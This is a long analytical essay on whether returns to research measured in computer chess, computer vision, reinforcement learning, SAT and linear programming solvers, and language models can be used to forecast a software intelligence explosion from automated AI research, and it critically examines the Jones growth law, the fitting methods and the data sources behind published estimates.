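# Do returns to AI research measured in one field hold in others?

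## What returns to research are and why forecasters borrow them

Returns to research measure how much progress a field gets for its research effort. Economists use r for the number of times a technology doubles in quality, in the long run, when the research going into it doubles. If the technology becomes four times as good, it has doubled twice and r is 2. If it becomes only 41% better, it has improved by half a doubling and r is 0.5. The measure comes from growth economics, where Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used it to study why many industries need ever more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. More recently, it has become the central number in forecasts of what happens when AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

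Those forecasts concentrate on software, because a company can use a better program at once, while a better chip takes years to design and manufacture. Their main subject is the software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by better software while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. In the simplest models, this happens if r for AI research is above one, and progress slows if r is below one.

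Nobody can measure that r directly, because it describes research that AI systems do by themselves on fixed hardware, and that kind of research has no track record. Companies are moving towards it quickly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But a few months of partial automation is too short a record to estimate r from. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) judge from a rough calculation that the feedback from AI into AI research is growing but still too weak to sustain itself.

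So forecasters take r from fields that have a history, such as computer chess, image recognition and language modelling, where humans did the research. The research institute Epoch AI explains this choice in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* by saying that software is arguably the closest available stand-in for the kind of research that goes into AI.

### The law of motion

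The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

Here A is the level of the technology and I is the amount of research being done at that moment. The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent β measures how quickly further proportional progress gets harder as the technology advances. If research is held steady, doubling A cuts the growth rate to 71% of its previous value when β is 0.5, and to half when β is 1. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the fishing-out effect, because researchers catch the easy ideas first.

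The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more research goes on at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 32%, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way, which economists call stepping on toes. Growth theorists usually cap λ at 1. Some statistical fits for software give higher values, which would mean that researchers working at the same time achieve more together than they would separately.

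Suppose that a field doubles its research once and then stays at the new level. The growth rate of A jumps by a factor of 2^λ. As A rises, β lowers the growth rate, which returns to its original value once A has grown by a factor of 2^(λ/β), or doubled λ/β times. The ratio λ/β is r, which combines the two exponents.

The same ratio follows from growth rates. If A and I both grow exponentially, the left-hand side of the law is constant, so A^(−β)I^λ must be constant too. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives βg_A = λg_I, where g_A and g_I are the growth rates of output and input, and therefore

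r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

The naive method, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call it in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimates r by dividing the observed growth rate of efficiency by that of research. If a field's efficiency grows at 60% a year and its research grows at 40%, r is 1.5. The method is sound when both series have settled into exponential growth, but it can be badly wrong when they have not and λ is small. Steady exponential growth in both series determines only the ratio of λ to β, so even when the method is sound, it can't give their separate values.

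Some authors define r using all the research a field has done so far, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson do in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Others use the research done in a single year. If research grows exponentially, the cumulative total and the yearly amount grow at the same rate, so the two definitions agree.

### Why one is the threshold

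As long as people do the research, I grows because companies and universities hire. Under full automation it grows because A does. Let A be the amount of research work that one unit of computation yields, and let c be the fixed stock of computation. Then, as Epoch AI sets out, research input is I = cA. Putting this into the law gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θc^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above one, every gain in A raises the growth rate. If they are equal, growth stays exponential. If λ is smaller, each gain lowers the growth rate, so progress continues but keeps slowing.

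In a simplified example from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If it takes six, they need three months. Doublings come faster if each takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slower if each takes more.

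Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table applies this formula to real estimates of λ and β. For returns above one, it uses Chan and colleagues' averages over three fields of AI, which are based on the fits in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). For returns below one, it uses Erdil and colleagues' fit to computer chess. Both rows start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues take as the recent pace for AI training efficiency.

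| Source of λ and β | λ | β | r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three AI fields | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.50 | 3.43 | 2.62 | 10.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.392 | 0.476 | 0.82 | 4.50 | 4.77 | 5.06 | 14.3 |

The two cases are less than four months apart after three doublings, but the gap then widens. Nine doublings, a gain of about 500-fold, take about 17 months in the upper row, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. In the lower row they take about 52 months, and progress has slowed to around 60% of its starting pace. A great deal of progress is therefore possible even if r is slightly below one. Both rows leave out the initial jump that a large automated workforce would bring; Forethought assumes in its own illustration that the first doubling takes one month.

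Whether progress speeds up depends on r, but how quickly it speeds up or slows down depends on λ − β. Forethought's illustration ignores stepping on toes, which amounts to setting λ to one. With λ at one, the chess value of r implies that each doubling takes 16% longer than the last, compared with 6% using the fitted exponents. A forecaster who has only the naive estimate has to guess λ − β.

If the doublings in the upper row kept shrinking forever, A would become infinite after about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below one as software approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how far off those limits are.

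Notation differs between papers, and r is easy to misread. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the equation for dA/dt. His r also has its threshold at one, but its other values mean something different. Many economists write φ for 1 − β, so the condition λ > β becomes φ + λ > 1.

### Which efficiency makes more researchers

The step I = cA holds for only one kind of efficiency. Software efficiency is how much a program achieves with a given amount of computation, relative to an earlier version. AI models have both a training efficiency, based on the computation needed to train them to a fixed level of performance, and an inference efficiency, based on the computation needed to run them at that level. Some studies instead measure sample efficiency, the amount of data a system needs to reach a fixed result.

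More efficient inference increases the number of automated researchers. If a model that can do a researcher's job comes to need half as much computation to run, the same hardware can run twice as many copies, each as good as before. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares this to population growth among automated researchers.

A doubling of training efficiency leaves the number of copies unchanged. A company can use it to train the same model for half the cost, or to train a better model for the same cost. A better model may well do better research, but to include that gain in the law, a forecaster must convert researchers' quality into an equivalent number of researchers. Forecasters commonly assume that effective research rises in proportion to training efficiency, which Chan and colleagues describe as potentially questionable. To illustrate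 the difficulty, Tadepalli notes that if quality and number are interchangeable, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The proportional assumption could overstate or understate the gain from better models. It understates the gain if no number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one.

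Sample efficiency is even further removed, because a system that learns a game from half as much play may still use as much computation as before to learn the game and to play it.

The computer vision data behind the early estimates of r measure training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning data measure sample efficiency, so Epoch AI warns that the threshold of one does not strictly apply to either. Chan and colleagues found in September 2026 that existing estimates for AI research still relied on training efficiency. A month later, Tadepalli published an estimate based mainly on inference efficiency.

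There is a little evidence, from one field early in its growth, that the efficiency of running AI systems and the efficiency of training them improve together. OpenAI found that the computation needed to run image recognition systems at a fixed accuracy halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, and that the computation needed to train them halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.

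Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition. In their model, the product of r and two other numbers must exceed one. Those numbers measure how strongly software efficiency raises AI capabilities and how strongly those capabilities raise research effort. If a doubling of training efficiency led to only half a doubling of effective research, r would have to be above 2.

### What a borrowed estimate assumes

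A forecaster who applies r from one field to automated AI research assumes that the same equation describes both, that their inputs and outputs are measured in comparable units, and that the research happens under similar conditions.

The equation keeps β and λ constant as A grows. Forethought defends this form by pointing to technologies, such as solar panels and transistors, whose costs fell exponentially while cumulative production grew exponentially, but concedes that most of its evidence is speculative or indirect. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, whereas the forecasts apply them to doublings every few months or weeks. Ord objects that the equation assumes continuous feedback, when AI improves in rounds and each successor takes time to build and train. If rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, growth can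 still outpace any exponential, but it cannot reach infinity in a finite time.

The estimate of r depends on the units used for output, A, which has no natural scale. If one analyst records a program's speed and another records its square, the second will get an r twice as large from the same history. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing the scale on which exponentially growing research leads to exponentially growing output. That rule narrows the choice but still allows more than one scale, because if a quantity grows exponentially, so does its square. But r = 1 marks the boundary of acceleration only on a scale where doubling A doubles the research workforce. Most estimates also leave out gains made after a model's initial training, and counting them would raise r.

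Erdil and colleagues measured research effort indirectly, using the number of tests run on a shared testing platform for chess research and the number of people publishing papers for vision research. The estimate of r also depends on how broadly the field is defined. A young specialty starts from a small base, so the number of specialists may grow much faster than the number of researchers in the wider discipline that supplies many of its ideas. If efficiency grows at 60% a year, specialists at 40% and the discipline at 20%, r is 1.5 on the narrow count and 3 on the broad one. Applying the estimate to automated research also requires that AI researchers affect progress just as human ones do. Cunningham and colleagues build in this assumption by combining people, automated researchers and the computation used for experiments into a single quantity of research effort, which lets them use data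 on human research.

The most important difference in conditions is hardware. In every field that supplies an estimate, computing power grew fast while researchers were improving the software, whereas a software intelligence explosion by definition happens without hardware growth. Some software advances help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, saves much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. If growing hardware made past software gains possible, historical estimates of r are too high for a world with fixed hardware. Forethought halves its range for r, from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2, largely for this reason. But better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.

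Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the case least favourable to acceleration. If research labour and computation for experiments are poor substitutes, the scarcer one limits output, and extra automated researchers soon run short of experiments to learn from. Acceleration then requires ideas to get easier to find as the technology advances (β below zero), however large λ is.

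## Computer chess, the field with the best data

Computer chess has the most detailed public record of research and progress of any software field with an estimate of r. The record comes from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers improve in the open. When someone proposes a change to the code, a testing platform called Fishtest plays the changed version against the current one on volunteers' computers. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to this record and found an r of 0.825, slightly below the threshold for acceleration.

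### From chess ratings to efficiency

Chess programmers measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. The Jones law needs a measure of efficiency, so Erdil and colleagues converted Elo into computation. A chess program plays better when it has longer to think, so a better program is worth a certain amount of extra thinking time. They assumed that a gain of ΔE points multiplies efficiency by

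exp(ΔE / 142.987)

On this scale, a new version that gains 99 points plays as well as the old one with half the computation. That is a doubling of inference efficiency, the kind of efficiency that would let the same hardware run more automated researchers.

The measure of research input was the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day. The data include this number for every day and 255 observations of Stockfish's strength from 2013 onwards.

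### Fitting a law that allows for luck

The Jones law describes smooth progress, but Stockfish's efficiency drifts upwards with small ups and downs, and leaps in 2020. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted a stochastic version of the law, which treats progress as a series of random draws. The average draw is a small improvement. The term A^(−β)I^λ sets the number of draws per day, which rises with the number of tests and falls as the program becomes more advanced.

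If the draws followed a normal distribution, a jump as large as the one in 2020 would be almost impossible, and fitting the model to that jump could distort the estimates of β and λ. Erdil and colleagues therefore used stable distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and others in which extreme values are far more common. They set the skew so that large jumps go upwards, and estimated from the data how common such jumps are. Simulations of the fitted model still seldom produce a jump like the one in 2020.

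They chose the parameters by maximum likelihood. For any values of β, λ and the numbers that describe the draws, one can calculate how probable each observed change in efficiency was, given the efficiency before it and the tests run in between. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record, and a computer searches for the values that maximize it. They estimated the margin of error by repeating the fit on 100 random resamplings of the data.

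The best fit gives β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, with standard errors of 0.066 and 0.079. At that λ, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by 31%. The standard error of r is 0.15, so r = 1 is only 1.2 standard errors above the estimate. The chess data suggest that progress slows but do not rule out acceleration.

Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests matters. If λ were zero, Stockfish would improve at the same pace however many tests people ran. A likelihood ratio test, which compares the best fit with and without that restriction, gave a p-value of about 0.004. They then fitted the models with and without the restriction to the first 80% of the observations and compared their predictions for the rest. The model in which tests matter gave the later data about 16 times the probability (a difference of 2.79 nats, or natural-log units), which is a modest margin for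 some 50 observations. The margin also depends on where they split the data. They chose 80% so that the earlier part would include the 2020 leap, because otherwise the result would have depended on which model happened to make large jumps more common. They concede that a different specification could overturn the finding.

Few fields have even this much evidence. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the same law to US productivity, the p-value for any effect of research was 0.13. Productivity and research rose so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data held only about three years' worth of information for telling β and λ apart. In chess the correlation is much weaker, so the fit can separate the two exponents.

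### Why dividing the growth rates gives 2.4

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a naive estimate of about 2.4. This is nearly three times the fitted value, and only the naive estimate is above the threshold.

The main reason is that Stockfish had not settled into steady growth. Write g for the growth rate of efficiency and g_I for that of tests. It follows from the Jones law that g itself changes at the proportional rate

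λg_I − βg

Dividing the growth rates gives r only when the two terms cancel, which happens when g = (λ/β)g_I. With the fitted exponents and tests growing by 23% a year, the steady growth rate for efficiency is 19% a year. Stockfish's efficiency was growing by 55% a year, far above that rate, and the formula implies that its growth rate should have been falling by about 17% a year. Much of the fast growth was left over from a time when improvements were easier to find, but the naive method counts all of it as a lasting return on growing research.

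Given enough time, the naive estimate would converge on the right answer, at a speed that depends on λ. Near the steady rate, the remaining gap halves every ln 2/(λg_I) years. With the chess values, that is 7.7 years, which is most of the period the data cover. If λ were ten times as large and β rose in proportion, r would be the same but the gap would halve in about nine months.

The 2020 leap explains less of the difference, because removing its first 90 points from roughly ten years of progress would lower the naive estimate only to about 2.

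This explanation assumes the fitted law is correct. If Stockfish had kept up its 55% growth and tests had grown at the same pace, the naive figure would have been the better guide.

### NNUE and the leap of 2020

The leap came from a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". A chess program searches through possible continuations and gives each resulting position a value. Until 2020, Stockfish calculated this value from chess concepts that experts had programmed by hand. NNUE instead calculates it using what it learned in training from the evaluations of millions of positions.

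Networks are slow to run, so a program that uses one can examine fewer positions in the same time. NNUE reduces this delay because a typical move changes only part of the board, so the program recalculates only part of the network. When developers switched off this shortcut in a 2023 version, the program ran 46% slower and lost about 68 Elo points. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, Stockfish with NNUE searched at about half its former speed yet played better.

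The technique came from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and programmers adapted it for Stockfish. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced the change on August 6, 2020, and reported a gain of 93 points over 60,000 fast games and 89 points over 40,000 longer ones. By the study's conversion, this change nearly doubled the program's efficiency. More gains followed as developers tuned the rest of the program to suit the network. In a tournament of past releases recorded in *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, version 12 was rated 174 points above version 11, while the four releases before version 12 had gained an average of 58 points each.

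NNUE is hard to fit into the Jones law. Much of the work behind it took place in shogi and never passed through Fishtest, so the input data omit that work and the result appears as luck in the fitted model. Erdil and colleagues note that one could instead count everyone who works on game-playing programs, including the shogi programmers.

The law also implies that a leap in efficiency makes further progress harder. But the three releases after version 12 gained an average of 74 points each, more than the releases before the leap. More testing may explain part of this. The network probably also helped by giving developers new things to improve. The handwritten evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network by August 2023, when developers deleted it, according to the documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration* on the chess site Lichess.

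### What a doubling of computation is worth

The estimate depends heavily on the conversion from Elo to computation. *Useful data* gives a rule for speedups of less than about 5%. Making the program 1% faster adds 1.43 Elo points in long games (60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move) and 2.10 in short games (10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move). The study's constant of 142.987 matches the rule for long games, but the study applies it to gains many times larger than 5%.

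Changing the constant rescales the measure of output, so r changes in inverse proportion. If doubling computation adds half as many points as the study assumes, r is twice as high. The table recalculates r using other measurements from *Useful data*.

| Measurement | Elo points per doubling of computation | r |
|---|---|---|
| Small speedups, long games (as in the study) | 99 | 0.83 |
| Small speedups, short games | 146 | 0.56 |
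| Version 7 with 20% more time | 145 | 0.56 |
| Version 15 with 20% more time | 93 | 0.88 |
| Version 17 against version 14, short games | 64 | 1.3 |
| Version 17 against version 14, long games | 41 | 2.0 |

The last two rows come from matches in which the older program, version 14, had extra time. With equal time, version 17 was about 165 points stronger in both short and long games, which the study's formula would convert into a roughly threefold gain in efficiency. But version 14 needed about six times as long to match version 17 in short games, and about 16 times as long in long ones.

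None of these rows is a better estimate for the whole history, because each describes particular versions under particular conditions. Even the choice of opening positions matters, since the same two programs were only 72 points apart in long games with a different set of openings. Still, extra time helped version 15 a third less than version 7 under the same conditions, which suggests that a fixed constant understates recent gains relative to early ones. Progress then appears to slow down more than it did, so the fitted β is probably too high and r too low. The standard error of 0.15 does not include any of this uncertainty.

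### Chess as a guide to AI research

A fit can show that tests and progress rise together without showing that tests cause progress. Volunteers may contribute more when the program is improving quickly. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, this happened in the summer of 2020, when NNUE's rising strength excited the chess programming community and more people joined the testing and training. If easy progress attracts effort, the estimate of λ is too high, because some of the gains attributed to the extra tests would have come anyway. If people instead work harder when progress stalls, the estimate is too low.

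Economists usually deal with this problem by finding something that changes the amount of research but affects progress in no other way. One example might be a university that lent Fishtest its idle computers every summer. Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable case with enough data. The problem matters because forecasters need to know how much progress additional research causes. An automated workforce would grow as its software became more efficient, whether or not the research looked promising.

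The number of tests also reflects both human work and computation, because people have to think of each change and computers have to play the games that test it. By version 16, Stockfish could use tens of thousands of processor cores for testing, so the number of tests could grow because more people had ideas or because more people lent machines. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, nevertheless uses the chess value of λ, rounded to 0.4, as the return to human labour.

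If hardware were fixed and automated programmers sent Fishtest twice as many changes, the queue would grow but the machines would complete no more tests. A more efficient Stockfish would not increase the number of tests either, because the games run on fixed clocks. In AI, by contrast, more efficient training reduces the compute that many experiments need. Better programmers could still gain more from each test by choosing changes that are more likely to work. The chess data can't show how much more, because they contain no separate measure of labour.

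Chess research has a fixed goal that is easy to check. A change is good if the program wins more games, and Fishtest can detect very small gains. A 1% speedup has nearly an 85% chance of passing one of its standard tests for long games. AI researchers want many abilities, some of which are hard to score, and a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. Easy, reliable testing probably helps many people work on Stockfish at the same time, so λ may be lower in AI research. But an AI researcher who runs out of ideas for improving one ability can move on to another, an option chess programmers don't have. That would make β lower in AI research too, so r could be higher or lower than in chess.

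Stockfish is also a mature program in a mature field. By 2013, programmers had been working on computer chess for more than 60 years and had already found many of the easy improvements. If improvements get harder to find as a field approaches its limits, the r measured in chess will be too low for a younger field such as language modelling. NNUE is a reason for caution about this argument, because this single borrowed technique gave Stockfish its largest improvement after decades of work on computer chess.

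Epoch AI still gives chess more weight than the other software fields in the study. The central estimates for those fields are all above one, but each uses a single average rate of progress, so the law's fit can't be tested. Epoch AI concludes that if AI research is anything like chess research, the result is weak evidence against a runaway acceleration. Forethought considers the chess estimate less relevant to the most advanced AI than the image recognition estimate. Epoch AI has the stronger argument on data quality, but the chess data are better mainly because observations are frequent and β and λ can be estimated separately. These advantages don't settle whether r is above or below one, because the conversion from Elo can by itself move the estimate across that threshold.

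Since the study, Stockfish 17.1 has gained up to 20 points on its predecessor, and Stockfish 18 has gained up to 46 points on version 17. Nobody seems to have refitted the law to include these releases, and the newer estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* do not cover chess. A refit would need more data and a better way to convert points into efficiency. A gain of 46 points is a 38% gain in efficiency by the study's formula, but more than a doubling at the rate implied by the long games between versions 14 and 17.

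## Vision, reinforcement learning, language models and solvers

The chess estimate is based on 255 measurements of one program's strength. For most other software, researchers have published only an average rate of improvement, such as efficiency doubling every nine months. One average can't determine β, λ and the constant θ in the Jones law. Erdil and colleagues nevertheless estimated r for four such fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), and two kinds of problem-solving software, SAT solvers and linear programming solvers. Ho and Whitfill applied the same method in 2025 and added language models.

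### Estimating r from one growth rate

The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a distribution that gives the plausibility of each value of β and λ before anyone looks at the data. Erdil and colleagues gave both exponents a half-Cauchy distribution, which covers the positive numbers and has a median of one and a very long tail. Its middle 90% runs from 0.08 to 12.7. Because r is the ratio of the exponents, this choice also fixes a prior for r, with a median of one and a 90% range from 0.027 to 37.5. Doubling research makes a technology 2% better at the bottom of that range and almost 200 billion times better at the top.

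In computer vision, efficiency doubled about 13 times between 2012 and 2022, while the number of researchers publishing on the subject doubled about nine times. For any choice of β, λ, initial rate of progress and amount of luck, a stochastic version of the Jones law gives the probability that efficiency would end up where it did. This version leaves out the sudden jumps that the chess model allowed, so the probability can be calculated exactly over a gap of many years.

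The posterior, or revised distribution, is the prior plausibility of each combination multiplied by this probability and rescaled. Most combinations with an r of 10, for example, imply far more than 13 doublings, so they lose nearly all their weight. For vision, the posterior has a median r of 1.44 and a 90% range from 0.82 to 2.42. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, compared with 1,400 times for the prior range.

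The table gives the results for all four fields. The growth in authors follows from the efficiency doubling times and the naive estimates.

| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Number of authors doubles every | Naive r | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
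| SAT solvers | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

More than 95% of the posterior for SAT solvers lies above one, compared with a little over half for linear programming. The range is narrowest where efficiency doubled most often, which makes sense because a field's starting pace matters less after many doublings. Efficiency doubled about 13 times in vision but only three times in linear programming, where the top of the range is nearly 13 times the bottom.

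### Why slow fields can have high returns

Because r compares two growth rates, a field that improves slowly can still have high returns if its research also grows slowly. Linear programming took more than eight times as long as vision to double its efficiency, but its number of authors took nine and a half years to double, against 13 months in vision, so the naive estimates of r are almost the same. SAT solvers improved less than half as fast as vision, but their r is more than twice as high because the number of people publishing on them grew by less than 9% a year.

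The growth in vision research, about 600-fold in ten years, looks extreme. Erdil and colleagues counted authors in OpenAlex, a database of academic papers that labels each paper by subject. For vision, they required both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" labels. Deep learning was still a small specialty in 2012, so a count of everyone in computer vision would probably have grown more slowly and given a higher r. For the other three fields, they used a single label. They concede that the results are sensitive to such choices and that they had too little data to compare them.

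### How much still depends on the prior

A single observation constrains the ratio of the exponents much more tightly than it constrains either exponent. In vision, the 90% range is 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and 0.22 to 4.1 for β, so the top of each range is about 20 times the bottom.

The median λ is above the usual cap of one in all four fields, ranging from 1.26 for linear programming to 2.14 for SAT solvers. The prior puts half its weight on values above one. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio of the two exponents is still reliable. Relying on the ratio may be reasonable for deciding whether progress accelerates, but forecasting how fast it accelerates requires both exponents. If a forecast takes them from these fits, much of the speed it predicts will come from the prior.

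The prior also contains a guess about how fast each field was improving at the start. Erdil and colleagues centred this guess on steady growth, with efficiency growing r times as fast as research. The naive method assumes this outright, so similar results are unsurprising. Their median estimate of r is 1% below the naive estimate in vision, 5% below in reinforcement learning and 15% below in SAT solving, but 29% below in linear programming. When progress is much slower than the initial guess, their method tends to attribute part of the slowness to diminishing returns, which lowers r. They acknowledge that this part of the prior has a significant effect.

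With only Stockfish's average growth rate, the single-observation method would probably have given an r for chess much closer to the naive 2.4 than to the fitted 0.83. Vision or reinforcement learning may also have been improving faster than they could sustain, and a single average can't rule that out. The Bayesian method is still preferable to simple division because it needs no stronger assumptions and gives some indication of the uncertainty.

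### Where the growth rates come from

The ranges in the table treat every doubling time as exact, although the original studies give wide margins or several different answers.

The vision figure comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They found that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, halved every 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. They fitted a formula to results from more than 100 models, predicting accuracy from training computation, number of training images and year of publication. They then calculated the rate of progress by comparing the effect of a later year with the effect of more computation.

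Assuming the same growth in authors, the ends of that interval give naive estimates of 3.7 and 0.5. The error in the doubling time alone therefore produces a wider range for r than the published one. Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates includes another based on vision, by Davidson and Houlden (2025), whose range of 0.4 to 3.6 has a more realistic width.

Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed that progress was equally fast in every year. Most of their models were recent, so they couldn't estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn against concluding that the pace was constant. This matters for β because a rate assumed to be constant can't provide evidence of slowing, even if progress did slow.

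The rate also depends on the accuracy chosen. In their model, the halving time falls from 7.7 months for 60% accuracy to less than one month for 88%, because older methods would need enormous amounts of computation to match the best recent ones. OpenAI's slower figure, a halving every 16 months, comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which used a low target, the accuracy of the 2012 network AlexNet. If the number of authors doubled every 13 months, that rate gives a naive r of about 0.8. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this approach understates progress, partly because the target is easy and partly because rerunning old models with modern software gives them the benefit of later improvements. Their argument favours the faster rate, but both measurements are defensible, and the choice between them determines whether vision crosses the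 threshold for acceleration.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used published training curves to find how many frames of play each system needed to match DQN, a system from 2015, on 57 Atari games. The lowest number of frames needed halved every 11 months. Matching other early systems instead gave halving times of 10 to 18 months, which correspond to naive estimates of 1.8 to 1.0. On simulated robot-control tasks, the halving time ranged from 4 to 24 months.

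Four years is also a short record for progress this uneven. Dorner found almost no improvement in 2016. Progress resumed in 2017, when researchers began training systems to predict the whole distribution of future rewards. An average that ended before this change would have been much lower. Some of the saving in frames may have required extra computation, since a larger network, or one that trains several times on the same frames, can learn more from each frame.

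Linear programming means finding the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost of a delivery plan, when all the costs and limits are linear. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran commercial solvers from the beginning and end of that period on the same computer. They compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each problem, and the new one was about nine times as fast on average, equivalent to speed doubling every 6.3 years.

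On mixed-integer problems, where some of the quantities must be whole numbers, the new solvers were about 50 times as fast, doubling in speed every three and a half years. If the research behind both kinds of solver grew at the same rate, the naive estimate would be 2.7 for mixed-integer problems and 1.5 for linear ones. The 50-fold figure leaves out a large part of the progress, because a speed-up can be measured only when both the old and new solvers finish. On one standard set of mixed-integer problems, no old solver could solve 149 of the problems within 24 hours. This omission matters less for linear problems, because the old solvers could eventually solve almost all the linear problems that today's solvers can.

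The estimate of r also depends on the period chosen. Koch and colleagues cite earlier work by Bixby and colleagues, who found that linear programming algorithms became about 1,000 times as fast between 1987 and 2001, doubling in speed roughly every 17 months. Progress slowed sharply afterwards, and the estimate uses only this slower period. Fitting both periods would give direct evidence of how much harder improvements became.

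The research count is also doubtful. The leading solvers are commercial products, and Koch and colleagues do not know exactly which features the companies added. The author count omits company programmers who improve a solver without publishing papers. The true r is lower than the estimate if the number of these programmers grew faster than the number of academic authors, and higher if it grew more slowly.

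### The SAT estimate and Moore's law

The highest r in the table has the weakest source. A SAT solver tries to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared a team of solvers from 2016 to 2019 running on a 1999 computer with a team of solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

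The new solvers on the old computer solved 77, 98 and 106 problems. The old solvers on the new computer solved 71, 76 and 93. Together, the solvers in each team solved 124 different problems. Fichte and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear winner", with a slight advantage for the new software. They did not calculate how much faster solvers had become, or how long their efficiency took to double.

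The doubling time of two years comes from one sentence in their abstract, which reports that progress in algorithms had at least as much impact as progress in hardware. Erdil and colleagues took Moore's law to mean that hardware efficiency doubles every two years, and assigned the same rate to the solvers. They are open about this derivation, but a forecaster who sees only a median of 3.54 and a range that excludes one could easily mistake this estimate for the strongest evidence of high returns.

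A doubling time of two years is probably too short. It implies a gain of about 1,400-fold over the 21 years in the estimate, but the contest's solvers ran on a single processor core, and hardware did not speed up such programs nearly as much. Koch and colleagues ran the same optimization software on a Pentium III, the type of processor in the contest's old computer, and on a modern machine, which was only about 20 times as fast. Over two decades, that is a doubling every 4.6 years. If SAT algorithms improved at that rate, the naive r would be about 1.8 instead of 4.2. The comparison is rough, because the programs and computers were different, and "at least as much" allows algorithms to have improved faster than hardware. But applying Moore's law to programs that gained much less from new chips could explain most of the apparent gap between SAT solvers and the other fields.

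### Papers, authors and the 2025 estimates

Ho and Whitfill re-estimated r for vision and reinforcement learning and made a new estimate for language models. Tadepalli gives their figures as 1.26 for vision (range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). Their central estimate for reinforcement learning is also above 1, but lower than their estimate for language models.

Ho and Whitfill measured research by counting papers. They describe this as the approach of previous work, but the 2024 study counted unique authors. Counting papers gives more weight to people who publish more, which Ho and Whitfill regard as an advantage because some researchers are more productive than others. The count can also grow without any additional research if people divide the same work into more papers.

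The switch from counting authors to counting papers is the most likely reason the vision estimate fell from 1.44 to 1.26. Both studies selected papers with the same two subject labels and used the same Bayesian method. The median and both ends of the range fell by similar proportions, between 11% and 14%, as they would if the research input had grown faster and little else had changed. If so, the number of papers doubled about every 11 months, compared with 13 months for authors. A slower efficiency trend would have had the same effect, and differences in the years covered or revisions to the database may have contributed.

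For language models, Ho and Whitfill counted papers labelled with both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". The resulting range is the only one for an AI field that lies entirely above one, but its lower end is only 7% above. In vision, an apparently minor change that went unremarked seems to have moved the whole range by more than 7%. The estimate for language models also assumes that they became more efficient at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for this weak, and suggest that progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Newer measures of language-model efficiency disagree by much more than 7%.

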